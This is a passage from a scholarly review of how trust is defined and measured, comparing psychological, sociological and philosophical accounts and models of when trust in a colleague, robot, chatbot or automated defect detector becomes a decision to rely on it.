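The choice of definition determines whether "people trust those they think competent" is an empirical claim. In the 1995 model it is a prediction that could fail. On the cognitive definition it is close to a tautology, so a researcher who found a low correlation between perceived ability and trust would suspect a flaw in the questionnaire. The choice also changes how particular cases are described. According to Mayer and colleagues, an employee who admires a mentor's ability but will not confess mistakes to them does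 not trust the mentor. On the cognitive definition, the employee trusts the mentor's ability to help but declines to rely on it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a researcher using the first would ask why the employee does not trust the mentor, while one using the second would ask why the employee does not rely on an ability they trust.

The definition most often set beside that of Mayer and colleagues comes from Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998). Their paper, *Not So Different After All*, compared how psychology, sociology, economics and organisation studies use the term. It defined trust as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they have "positive expectations" of what someone else intends or will do. Rousseau and colleagues were as firm as Mayer and colleagues that trust is neither a behaviour, such as cooperating, nor a choice, such as taking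 a risk. But they also thought that writers who define trust as confident, positive expectation mean much the same as those who define it as willingness.

Colquitt and Rodell (2011), in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, think willingness to be vulnerable should be kept separate from confident expectations. Questionnaires about confident expectations typically ask whether the trustee is competent, skilled, caring or fair, and Mayer and colleagues would class all of those answers as perceived trustworthiness. Colquitt and Rodell surveyed 202 employees twice, four months apart, about their immediate supervisors, with separate questions on ability, benevolence, integrity and the willingness to be vulnerable. They used factor analysis, which tests how many distinct things a set of answers seems to measure. A model that kept trust separate from the three perceptions fitted the answers best.

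This result is weaker than it first appears. In the first survey, merging ability, benevolence and integrity into one factor raised the measure of misfit from 1,163 to 1,915. Adding trust to the merged factor raised it only to 1,974. That last increase is still too large to be chance, but employees evidently distinguished a supervisor's ability from benevolence or integrity far more sharply than they distinguished the three together from trust. Colquitt and Rodell did not report a model that merged trust with ability alone, which would have been the most direct test of the cognitive definition.

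They also tested what predicted trust four months later, controlling for the employee's initial trust in the supervisor. Benevolence and integrity each predicted later trust, with standardised coefficients of .19 and .21, but ability added nothing significant. Ability may still matter, because its effect may already have been present in the first trust rating. These employees had been with their employers for eleven years on average, and many probably knew their supervisor's skills well.

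Mayer and his co-authors reassessed the model in 2007 and kept willingness to be vulnerable as the definition. They extended the model from individuals to groups and organisations, and paid more attention to controls. They argued that when perceived risk exceeds trust, a control system can lower the risk until the truster is willing to act. They also argued that very strong controls can stop trust from developing, because the truster cannot tell whether good conduct comes from the trustee or from the controls. For example, an inspector who sees a colleague work only under close supervision learns little about what the colleague would do alone.

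### How strongly each factor predicts trust and risk taking

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is the best numerical test of the model. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and covers 132 independent samples of adults in work settings. To avoid the tautology, Colquitt and colleagues excluded from their trust estimates any questionnaire that measured trust by asking about the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity. Their measure of risk taking included delegating an important task, sharing information openly, going without monitoring or safeguards, and deferring to the trustee. Most of these acts are forms of reliance.

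The table gives their correlations, which they adjusted upwards to allow for imperfect measurement, with the number of people behind each.

| Predictor | Correlation with trust | People | Correlation with risk taking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | .67 | 3,885 | .38 | 1,420 |
| Perceived benevolence | .63 | 3,326 | .32 | 675 |
| Perceived integrity | .62 | 7,284 | .38 | 1,307 |
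| Propensity to trust | .27 | 1,514 | .15 | 1,460 |
| Trust itself | – | – | .42 | 1,384 |

Ability, benevolence and integrity look almost equally important in the first column, partly because people who rate a trustee highly on one tend to rate them highly on the others. When Colquitt and colleagues estimated the contribution of each with the others held constant, ability had the largest coefficient, at .39, compared with .26 for benevolence, .15 for integrity and .12 for propensity. Judged ability is therefore the strongest single predictor of willingness to be vulnerable, but a correlation of .67 still leaves more than half the variation in trust unexplained. If judged ability and trust were the same thing, their correlation should be close to 1 after adjusting for measurement error.

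The correlation between integrity and trust also differed greatly by type of trustee. It was .67 for leaders and only .13 for co-workers, though the co-worker figure comes from just four samples with very different results. The correlation between ability and trust hardly varied, at .68 for leaders and .62 for co-workers.

Trust predicted risk taking less strongly than perceived ability predicted trust. The correlation between trust and risk taking was .42, so differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in risk taking, as one would expect if perceived risk and other circumstances also matter. A bigger problem for the model is that ability and integrity still predicted risk taking when trust was held constant, with coefficients of .12 and .15 alongside .25 for trust. According to the 1995 diagram, they should affect risk taking only through trust. The result would be less surprising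 under the cognitive definition, where a judgement of ability can lead to reliance without first creating a general willingness to be vulnerable.

Imperfect measurement could produce the same pattern. If a questionnaire captures only part of a person's trust, perceived ability will seem to have its own effect because it is correlated with the part the questionnaire missed. Many of the studies also took both measures from the same person at the same time, which can inflate the correlations. It also leaves unclear whether people rely on others because they think them able, or think well of them because they have had to rely on them.

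A newer and larger meta-analysis, *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), gives a lower figure for ability. It pooled 2,185 effect sizes from 338 studies of trust between people. The trustee's expertise correlated at .41 with how trustworthy the truster found them, reliability at .32, and the truster's own propensity to trust at .22. These figures do not really contradict those of Colquitt and colleagues, because Hancock and colleagues mostly combined trust and perceived trustworthiness into one outcome. In the terms of the 1995 model, much of the .41 correlation is between two perceptions of the trustee, so it is weak evidence about willingness to be vulnerable.

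Hancock and colleagues also criticise the 1995 model for being too narrow, especially about context. In their data, belonging to the same group as the trustee correlated with perceived trustworthiness at .57, more strongly than expertise did, and sharing an understanding of the task correlated at .42. Mayer and colleagues treat context as something that alters the other parts of their model. The correlation with group membership is compatible with this view, since people may credit members of their own group with more benevolence or integrity.

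### Can a machine be the trustee?

An inspector who leaves the castings to an automated detector stands to lose as much as one who leaves them to a colleague, so the vulnerability in the definition applies to machines too. Perceived ability also applies. The requirement that the truster see the trustee as acting by its own will is harder to meet. An inspector who regards the detector as a camera with some software is, like the farmer, taking a risk on a process that has no will. Perceived benevolence and integrity do not apply to such a machine, only to the people who made or run it.

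The requirement concerns what the truster perceives, so it doesn't exclude every machine. Someone who thinks a chatbot wants to help them could trust it in the full sense of the 1995 model, while someone who uses it for the same task but thinks of it as a program would only be taking a risk. If both people judge the chatbot able to do the task, stand to lose something, and act on its answers, it seems a mistake to say that only one of them trusts it.

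Lee and See in effect drop the requirement, since their definition keeps vulnerability but requires only an "agent". The cognitive definition drops it too, but can still exclude the weather, because the farmer has not given the weather a task and does not judge whether it can do one. The inspector does judge whether the detector can do its task.

Some researchers who study robots want to give vulnerability a larger role. Hannibal (2023), in *The Trust Vulnerability Relation*, uses conceptual analysis to argue that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, and that trust in a robot arises in particular encounters, at specific times and places. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how far people trust a robot without saying what they stand to lose in the encounter. If Hannibal is right, the plant visitor's well-informed opinion of the detector is not trust, even though it might be identical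 to the inspector's.

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, examined whether the kind of vulnerability matters. They screened 5,309 abstracts and found 21 usable studies, published between 2011 and 2020, with 36 effect sizes. Each effect size compares people's trust under two conditions, such as a robot with one voice or another, or with a good or bad reputation. After they removed four outliers, the average difference was 0.33 standard deviations, so the changes researchers made to robots tended to raise trust modestly.

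They then sorted the studies by how the participant was vulnerable:

| Situation | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Being asked for sensitive information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Playing an economic game with money at risk | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Working close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Of the four situations, only relying on a robot of uncertain competence had an effect clearly above zero. The data do not support McKenna and colleagues' inference that a robot's performance is the most promising route to trust, and that trust is hard to earn where people fear for their privacy or safety. A test found no significant difference between the four situations (p = 0.53), and the estimate for large robots rests on only three effect sizes. The studies of uncertain competence mostly varied such things as the robot's voice,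 gaze, physical form or what it said about itself, rather than how well it performed. The one study that compared a learning algorithm with a non-learning one was among the outliers.

Two of the researchers also used their own judgement to assign each study to a situation, and no one asked the participants how exposed they felt. A participant told to rely on a small robot in a railway-building game may have felt no vulnerability. To learn whether vulnerability changes trust in a machine, an experimenter would have to keep the robot the same, vary what the participant stands to lose, and measure the participant's opinion of the robot's ability separately from their willingness to depend on it.

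## What a judgement of ability leaves out: feeling, goodwill and betrayal

An inspector might judge a colleague able to check the castings, and leave the batch to them, without feeling anything for the colleague. But if the colleague then sleeps through the shift, the inspector will probably resent it, whereas if the automated detector freezes overnight, the inspector will be annoyed and call maintenance. Many sociologists and philosophers take this difference as a sign that trust is more than a judgement of someone's ability. Some argue that trust involves feeling. Others accept that it may be a belief, but think the belief must also concern the trustee's motives or obligations. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the other.

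### Trust based on reasons and trust based on feeling

In *Trust as a Social Reality*, the sociologists Lewis and Weigert (1985) described trust as having cognitive, emotional and behavioural sides, which people normally experience as one thing. On the cognitive side, people sort others into the trustworthy, the distrusted and the unknown, for what they take to be "good reasons". On their account, these reasons never fully justify trust, so the truster always makes a "leap" beyond the evidence. Trusting with no knowledge at all would be a gamble, while complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary. People have reached trust when they no longer want more evidence.

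The emotional side of trust is a bond between the parties, which explains why betrayal causes outrage. Lewis and Weigert give the example of doctors who perform unnecessary operations on elderly people to collect government payments. Lewis and Weigert think the abuse of trust angers the public much more than the breach of the law does. The behavioural side is acting as if other people's uncertain actions were certain, when a mistake would have serious consequences. This is close to what psychologists call reliance, but Lewis and Weigert count it as part of trust.

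Lewis and Weigert call trust "cognitive trust" when reasons predominate and "emotional trust" when feeling does. Even their cognitive trust contains some feeling. They write that without any feeling, only a cold-blooded prediction or a calculated risk would remain, and without any reasons, only blind faith. An inspector who has re-examined thousands of castings and concluded that the detector rarely misses a crack has cognitive trust as Huang and colleagues define it, but Lewis and Weigert would probably call it a prediction.

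They also suggest that the more trust depends on feeling rather than reasons, the less it will weaken when the trustee behaves badly. This claim could be tested, but their paper is theoretical and does not test it.

### McAllister's study of managers

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, turned the distinction into a questionnaire. He studied 194 managers and professionals, reached through an executive business programme at a university in southern California. Each initial participant made two lists of colleagues of similar rank from other departments, one of people they worked with well and one of people they worked with less well, and chose one person from each list to take part. This gave 175 pairs in which one person rated their trust in the other.

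The participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with eleven statements. Six measured cognition-based trust, including statements that the colleague was professional and dedicated, had a track record that gave no reason to doubt their competence, and would not create extra work through carelessness. The other five measured affect-based trust, including statements that the two could freely share their feelings and hopes, and that both would feel a loss if one of them moved to another job.

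McAllister calls trust "cognition-based" when it rests on reasons, which may concern dependability as well as skill. An inspector who thought a colleague brilliant but lazy would give them a low score on McAllister's scale, which covers both the competence belief and the disposition belief, along with the colleague's general reputation.

The answers fitted a model with two kinds of trust better than a model with one. The two kinds correlated at .63, and cognition-based trust averaged 5.43, against 4.71 for affect-based trust. Managers had more affect-based trust in colleagues they met often and in colleagues who reported taking a personal interest in them. Those with more affect-based trust also said they did more to help the colleague and noticed more readily when the colleague was having trouble.

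McAllister thought that people need some confidence in a colleague's dependability before they become attached, and that the attachment can later outlast the evidence that supported it. Cognition-based trust strongly predicted affect-based trust, but he measured both at the same time, so he could not test whether affect-based trust also influenced cognition-based trust.

The managers probably had better reasons for their cognition-based trust than the main analysis suggests. That analysis found no significant relationship between this trust and the colleague's reliability at work, professional qualifications or shared ethnic background. However, the colleagues had rated their own reliability, and nearly all of them rated it highly, with an average of 6.22 out of 7. A third person, usually a superior, also rated each colleague's performance, and those ratings correlated with cognition-based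 trust at .40 and with affect-based trust at only .18.

McAllister had also planned to test whether managers with more cognition-based trust checked on their colleagues less. He dropped the test because he could not statistically separate the answers about checking from low cognition-based trust. Judging a colleague dependable may still differ from leaving them unchecked, because the statements used to measure the two overlapped. One statement about checking was that the colleague was "not the sort of coworker I need to monitor closely", which is itself a judgement of dependability, and one of the trust statements also mentioned monitoring. To separate judgement from behaviour, a researcher would have to count how often each manager checked.

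### How emotional is affect-based trust?

Later researchers have used McAllister's scale widely, but it may not measure feeling very well. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature...*, asked 31 experts to classify the scale's statements. The experts rated the cognition-based statements "cognitive" 74% of the time, but rated the affect-based statements "affective" only 43% of the time. Most thought the statement about a shared sense of loss was emotional, but only three of the 31 thought so of the statement about talking freely about difficulties at work.

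Legood and colleagues conclude that both halves of the scale mostly measure beliefs, the cognition-based half about the colleague and the affect-based half about the relationship. They also cite a meta-analysis of trust in teams in which the two kinds of trust correlated at .76. If they are right, McAllister's results are good evidence that trust at work involves more than judged competence, but much weaker evidence that the additional part is a feeling.

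The distinction can still help predict what people will do. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024) compared people's intentions to rely on someone with their intentions to confide in them. High cognition-based trust could mostly make up for low affect-based trust when people were deciding whether to rely on someone, but not whether to confide in them. An inspector who thinks a colleague is cold but thoroughly dependable might leave the castings to them, but would not tell them about a mistake that could get the inspector fired.

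### Both kinds of trust towards AI

In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), De Duro, Veltri and colleagues adapted McAllister's distinction to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and based their scale on the 521 who had used such a system. The affective factor, which they named "closeness", had three statements, about feeling dismay without the system, sharing concerns about one's wellbeing with it, and spending a lot of time improving one's prompts. The cognitive factor also had three, about relying on the system for work, trusting it more than other people, and trusting its results while keeping the final say.

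De Duro and colleagues named the cognitive factor "reliance", which can be confused with the behaviour of relying on an agent. A respondent who agrees that they keep the final say is also describing a limit on their reliance, but that answer raises their score.

The two factors correlated at .94 in the final model, which allows for measurement error. The same correction would raise McAllister's correlation of .63 only to about .70. Some of the statistical criteria favoured a single factor, and De Duro and colleagues kept two partly because theory and earlier research distinguished them. Their survey therefore gives little reason to think that users separate a warm attitude to a chatbot from a high opinion of it, at least when answering these six questions.

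It also reveals less about judged ability than the label "cognitive" suggests. De Duro and colleagues removed one of the original statements, that language models mostly perform tasks with competence and precision, without hallucinations (confident falsehoods), because it was related almost equally to both factors. None of the remaining cognitive statements is directly about whether the system is competent.

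Trust in AI may also include moral judgements, which need not involve warmth. Everett and colleagues describe a model that separates performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. Autonomous weapons, for example, might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because the weapons seem less moral. Such a judgement is still an evaluation, and people can make it whether or not the machine has motives.

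### Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance

Philosophers have been more concerned with how trust differs from merely counting on something than with how many kinds of trust a questionnaire can detect. Much of their discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which she writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but with suspicion. They may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profits.

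On her account, to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards you, not just on their habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with you. A comedian relies on the audience's reactions and a blackmailer on the victim's fear, but neither is trusting anyone. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit and, at the same time, trust the shopkeeper to want customers to stay healthy.

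Baier observes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. They had good evidence for predicting what he would do, but they were not trusting him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Philosophers have turned this observation into a test. Someone trusts another party, rather than merely relying on it, if resentment or a sense of betrayal would be justified when that party fails. Feeling angry is not enough, since people may also get angry at a printer. By this test, the inspector trusts the colleague but merely relies on the detector, whose failure would justify only disappointment.

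The test is less helpful for failures of ability. Suppose the colleague carefully examines every casting and still misses a crack. The inspector has no reason to feel betrayed, even though they fully trusted the colleague. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier discusses a similar case from a story by John Updike. A father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into a swimming pool, and then fails to catch him. The mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother.

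Baier finds this reasonable, because the father meant well but misjudged what he could do, and "incompetence is more easily remedied than ill will". The mother could be counted on to attack anyone who endangered her child, like "a well-programmed robot", but Baier does not think being dependable in this way made her trustworthy. Harold still trusted his father, though Baier adds that he learned what not to expect from him, and he presumably thought less of his father's ability to catch him.

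A failure of ability can sometimes be a betrayal, or close to one. Baier also describes an exercise in which one patient tells another "Trust me!" and then proves too weak to catch them. She thinks anger is natural here, because the catcher gave an assurance without the strength to back it up. A colleague who lied about being an expert at finding cracks would let the inspector down in the same way.

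### Goodwill, responsibility or commitment

Baier's account of trust requires a belief in the trustee's goodwill as well as their competence. Later philosophers have mostly agreed that trust requires more than a judgement of ability, but many doubt that the missing element is goodwill. Among the reasons given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people seem able to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Another is that relying on someone's goodwill is not always trust. Holton's example is a confidence trickster, who relies on a victim's kindness but does not trust the victim.

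In Karen Jones's 1996 account, the truster is optimistic about the trustee's goodwill and competence, and expects the trustee to be "favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them. Jones treated this optimism as an affective attitude, not a belief. Zac Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012), objects that she makes trust too much like hope, and so treats people as trusting when they clearly are not. He argues that trust is better understood as a type of belief, and that the truster believes the trustee owes them goodwill. A trickster has no such belief about a victim. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement. She thought goodwill excluded too many cases if it meant friendly feeling, and became a "meaningless catchall" if it covered every decent motive.

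Holton proposes that to trust people is to rely on them while treating them as persons who are responsible for what they do, and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. He calls this the participant stance. It explains how an inspector could judge a colleague and a detector equally accurate but trust only the colleague.

Hawley replies that people can take this stance without trusting. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night while thinking of her as a responsible person. But if he knows that she does not want her cooking to become a matter of trust, he has no reason to feel betrayed when she stops.

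Hawley argues that the dinner example lacks a commitment. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment can be unspoken or come with a job, as it does for a colleague on the night shift. Cohen requires the truster to rely on someone because of their commitment, but Hawley does not require the commitment to motivate them. Her account also covers distrust, which means thinking someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The inspector can therefore distrust a careless colleague without suspecting ill will. An ordinary detector has no commitments, so neither trust nor distrust fits it.

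This account also has counterexamples. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who has bought insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do so, but he does not seem to distrust them. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck. The officers were safer in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. The rescuers did their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed.

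These philosophers do not agree on what is missing, but they have identified a difference that estimates of ability do not capture. Margaret Urban Walker describes it as a difference between two kinds of expectation. The inspector expects that the detector will find the cracks, which is a prediction. The inspector also expects the colleague to look for them, meaning that the colleague ought to.

### Hardin's cognitive alternative

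Russell Hardin explained trust without appealing to warmth or moral expectations. On his encapsulated-interest account, a trustee is trustworthy when their own interest in continuing the relationship leads them to consider the truster's interests. Trusting them is appropriate when the truster can reasonably expect this. If the Norwegian shipowner wanted to keep borrowing from Hambros, for example, he had his own reason to care whether the bank got its money back.

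Hardin's theory is a rival to Baier's because it bases trust on reasonable expectations about interests. These are expectations about motives, so his account is no closer than hers to a pure judgement of ability. A banker could be certain that the shipowner was able to repay but doubt that he had any interest in doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the theory with the example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees reasonably well, but only to keep them around so that he can fantasise about them. Their interests are partly encapsulated in his, and he may be quite reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. This is a good objection if the theory is meant to explain what makes someone worthy of trust, but it is less damaging if the theory is meant to explain why people often cooperate successfully with others whose character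 they know little about.

The two theories may describe different routes to trust. *Probing the Links between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion* reports a survey experiment in which emotion played a larger part in producing trust when the trustee seemed to have goodwill or a virtuous character than when they seemed to have an encapsulated interest or to face social constraints.

### Trust as no longer asking

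C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that people can trust objects as well as other people. In the form of trust he describes, someone relies on a thing and stops asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope climbs without wondering whether it is strong enough, and people can have the same attitude to a search engine or an online calendar. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because nobody has the time or mental capacity to keep checking everything they depend on.

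He also thinks objects can betray people. When someone trusts a calendar in this way, they make it part of how they think and act, much as they do their own memory, and its failure can feel like a failure of their own mind. If this is right, the betrayal test does not separate people from machines as clearly as Baier's example of Kant suggests.

Nguyen's account raises a different problem for the cognitive definition than Baier's or Hawley's. They think an evaluation of ability leaves something out, whereas trust in Nguyen's sense begins when the truster stops evaluating. An inspector who checks the detector's results against their own every night may have a high and well-informed opinion of it, but does not yet trust it in this sense. Another inspector may trust it, having stopped wondering about it years ago or never having wondered at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes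 a related debate about whether monitoring a person beyond some point means not really trusting them.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. An inspector can judge that the detector can do its task and then, because of that judgement, stop questioning it. But the inspector may remember the judgement long after the evidence for it is out of date, and some people stop questioning without ever making such a judgement. In those cases, an account that begins with an evaluation would wrongly describe how the reliance came about.

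### The two meanings of "reliance"

Most of these philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance, or as Hawley puts it, reliance "plus some extra factor". Lee and See, and most of those who study people using automation, treat trust as an attitude that helps to cause reliance. The two groups can therefore use the same words for different situations:

| Situation | In research on automation | For Baier, Holton or Hawley |
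|---|---|---|
| The inspector thinks the detector able but re-examines every casting | Trust without reliance | No trust, and little or no reliance |
| The inspector thinks the detector able and stops checking | Trust and reliance | Reliance without trust |
| The inspector doubts the detector but lets the batch through because the line is too fast | Reliance without trust | No trust; reliance only if the inspector plans on the castings being sound |
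| The inspector leaves the batch to a colleague who has promised to check it | Trust and reliance, if the inspector thinks well of the colleague | Trust, which is a kind of reliance |

The third situation shows that psychologists and Holton mean different things by "reliance". Psychologists count letting the batch through as relying on the detector. Holton ties reliance to planning, so on his account an inspector who lets the batch through but warns the customer to expect cracked parts is not relying on the detector.

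This difference explains much of the disagreement about whether people can trust AI. Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers consider trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", because AI has no goodwill and cannot respond to commitments. These philosophers say that people only rely on AI, by which they mean that it is the wrong kind of thing to trust, however highly people think of it and however much they use it. An experimenter might instead take them to mean that people use AI without thinking well of it, which is an empirical claim and often false.

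Ordinary usage of "trust" is broader. Everett and colleagues cite research in which participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This shows that people commonly use the word for machines, though not that AI can have goodwill. Castelfranchi and Falcone, in *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science* (2020), also hold that trust can apply to instruments and technologies, while accepting that it combines rationality and feeling.

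### What the arguments count against

A judgement of ability plainly fails as a definition of everything people mean by "trust". The inspector may be sure that a colleague can find every crack, but know that the colleague intends to let some through to get the inspector into trouble. Nobody would say that the inspector trusts this colleague with the castings. Adding the disposition belief rules out this case, because the inspector does not believe the colleague will do the job. But Kant's neighbours still meet both conditions, since they believed that he could keep to his routine and that he would.

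The philosophers' arguments show only that cognitive trust is one kind of trust, or one part of it, and that a person can have it without being in a position to be betrayed. The betrayal test does not show that cognitive trust is unreal or unimportant. Huang and colleagues use the term for one particular evaluation, and Baier's and Jones's accounts both require the truster to make something like it. A patient who is certain of a surgeon's goodwill still needs to know whether the surgeon can operate.

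The claims about feeling and habit matter more for the step from evaluation to reliance. An inspector who is fond of a colleague may explain away a missed crack that would have lowered their opinion of anyone else. Their evaluation is still cognitive trust, which need not be accurate or impartial. But a theory in which people revise their evaluations to fit the evidence will make wrong predictions about this inspector, and about one who stopped paying attention to the detector's results years ago.

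A machine's ability can be judged even though it has no goodwill. The inspector can still be right or wrong about how many cracks the detector will miss, and has good reason to find out before relying on it to check a batch. Resentment may also be justified, but towards people rather than the machine. If the manufacturer knew that the detector missed a common type of crack and hid the test results, the inspector would have good reason to feel betrayed by the manufacturer.

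## How an evaluation becomes a decision to rely

An inspector's opinion of the defect detector can change slightly, but at the start of a shift the inspector either leaves the batch to it or does not. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat the degree of trust as continuous and the decision to delegate as all-or-nothing. To predict the decision, a theory needs a threshold for how much trust is enough. Researchers have proposed comparing trust with the risk in the situation, with the value of the other options, or with the truster's confidence in their own ability.

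### Trust and perceived risk

Mayer and colleagues propose that a truster relies on someone when trust exceeds perceived risk, but they do not specify a scale for comparing the two. Trust in their model is a willingness, which they suggest measuring with a survey, while perceived risk is a belief about gains and losses. If an inspector's willingness is 5 out of 7 and a cracked casting would cost £4,000, there is no useful way to say which is greater. Measuring both on a seven-point scale would not solve the problem, because the wording of the questions could affect which score was higher.

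A researcher could put trust and risk on the same scale by defining trust as the greatest risk the truster would accept with this trustee. If an inspector would leave a batch of gate hinges to a colleague, but not a batch of brake parts, the inspector's trust lies somewhere between the risks of the two. The rule that people rely on someone when trust exceeds risk is then true by definition for those batches, but it could still predict what the inspector will do with others.

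Even without a common scale, the rule implies that people will rely less as perceived risk grows. This is plausible when they have a safe alternative. Hambros could have refused to lend to the Norwegian shipowner and lost nothing, so a larger loan would have required more trust. But an inspector who does not leave the batch to a colleague has to check it, and might also miss a crack. If the customer doubles the penalty for cracked parts, an inspector who thinks the colleague is better at finding them has more reason to rely on the colleague.

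Mayer and colleagues recognise that the available alternatives matter and that people with none may cooperate without trust, but their rule does not include alternatives. A patient may have serious doubts about the only surgeon who can operate in time, see the danger clearly, and still agree to the operation.

The rule also omits what the truster might learn. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may have to become vulnerable to a new manager to find out how the manager will treat them. They compare this to blind faith, but it could also be a sensible experiment if the first risk is small.

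### Expected value and a limit on damage

*Principles of Trust for MAS* describes trust as a bet and uses the degree of trust as the basis for a rational decision to delegate. In their later paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone write that a truster has enough trust when the risk they accept in case of failure is smaller than the expected benefit of success, and add that the full calculation must include the alternatives. A simple version treats the degree of trust as a probability of success, *p*. If success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, the truster relies on the trustee when

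*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > value of the best alternative

If the best alternative is to do nothing, with a value of zero, the condition becomes *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). The truster then needs a probability above 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and above 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain. This is the bet Coleman described in the Hambros case, and it makes precise the idea that greater risks require greater trust.

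The psychologist Morton Deutsch restricted trust to cases in which the truster would lose more from failure than they would gain from success. Under the formula, these are the decisions that require a probability of success above 0.5. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary, since small everyday risks require some trust too. The formula supports their objection, because nothing in it changes abruptly at 0.5.

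The inspector can rely on the detector or check the castings by hand. Suppose a batch is worth +10 if no cracked part gets through and −10 otherwise. The inspector estimates a 0.90 chance of success with the detector and a 0.85 chance by hand. Relying on the detector is worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 = 8, while checking by hand is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7, so the inspector relies on the detector. The table shows what happens when circumstances change.

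| Situation | Chance of success: detector / inspector | Value of relying | Value of checking by hand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.90 / 0.85 | 8 | 7 | Rely |
| Detector takes effort to set up, at a cost of 2 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 6 | 7 | Check |
| Same effort, but success is worth +30 and failure −30 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 22 | 21 | Rely |
| Line running too fast, original stakes, no set-up cost | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0 | −4 | Rely |

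The effort of setting up the detector reverses the inspector's choice, although the inspector's opinion of the detector has not changed. The inspector would use the detector despite this effort if its chance of success rose above 0.95, or if the stakes rose enough for its small advantage in accuracy to outweigh the effort.

On the fast line, the inspector relies on a detector they think is no better than a coin toss, because they expect to do even worse themselves. This choice depends on there being only two options. If the inspector could hold the batch until morning, and it would be worth +1 after the delay, they would do that instead.

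A truster may refuse to rely on a trustee even when the expected value is favorable. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, which varies from person to person. If the possible damage exceeds it, the truster will not rely on the trustee, however unlikely failure is and however large the reward. For example, suppose success is worth +10, failure is worth -100, and the inspector will not accept a possible loss of more than 50. The inspector would refuse to use the detector even if its chance of success were 0.9999, which would give it an expected value of nearly +10.

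An inspector who refuses because of this limit should keep refusing as the detector improves, whereas one who refuses because the expected value is too low should change their mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone offer no data, but an experimenter could test this by raising the detector's accuracy while keeping the possible damage the same.

However, the limit can't help the inspector choose when every option could cause the same damage. The inspector may also miss the crack, with the same loss of 100, so a strict limit would rule out checking by hand as well. The limit makes more sense if the inspector minds some losses more than others. They might find it intolerable if they left the check to a machine and it missed a fatal defect, but bearable if they missed the defect themselves after looking carefully. The calculation should then give the two failures different values.

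Castelfranchi and Falcone consider a decision to rely rational if the trust behind it is well grounded and sufficient for the perceived risk. An inspector can therefore choose badly by believing the manufacturer's brochure too readily, or by judging the detector correctly but relying on it when their trust is too low for the risk they perceive. Better information about the detector would help only with the first mistake.

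The same kind of calculation can apply when the trustee's goals differ from the truster's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask when an AI system is aligned well enough with human values to justify delegating decisions to it. The alignment does not necessarily have to be perfect, just as the inspector does not need a perfect detector.

### Trust and self-confidence

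In 1994, the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job, and take manual control otherwise. These two judgements fit more naturally on a common scale than trust and perceived risk do, because both are about success at the same task. Comparing them leads to the same choice as comparing expected values if automatic and manual control are the only options, neither has other disadvantages, and success and failure have the same value whoever does the work.

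The evidence came from a simulated pasteurisation plant, described in Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators could use automatic controllers or run parts of the plant by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee introduced faults and recorded how the ratings and the choice of control changed from trial to trial.

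The first of four experiments showed that a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The third experiment confirmed the pattern with different faults and showed that these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. Low trust can therefore lead people to watch a machine more closely even if they keep using it.

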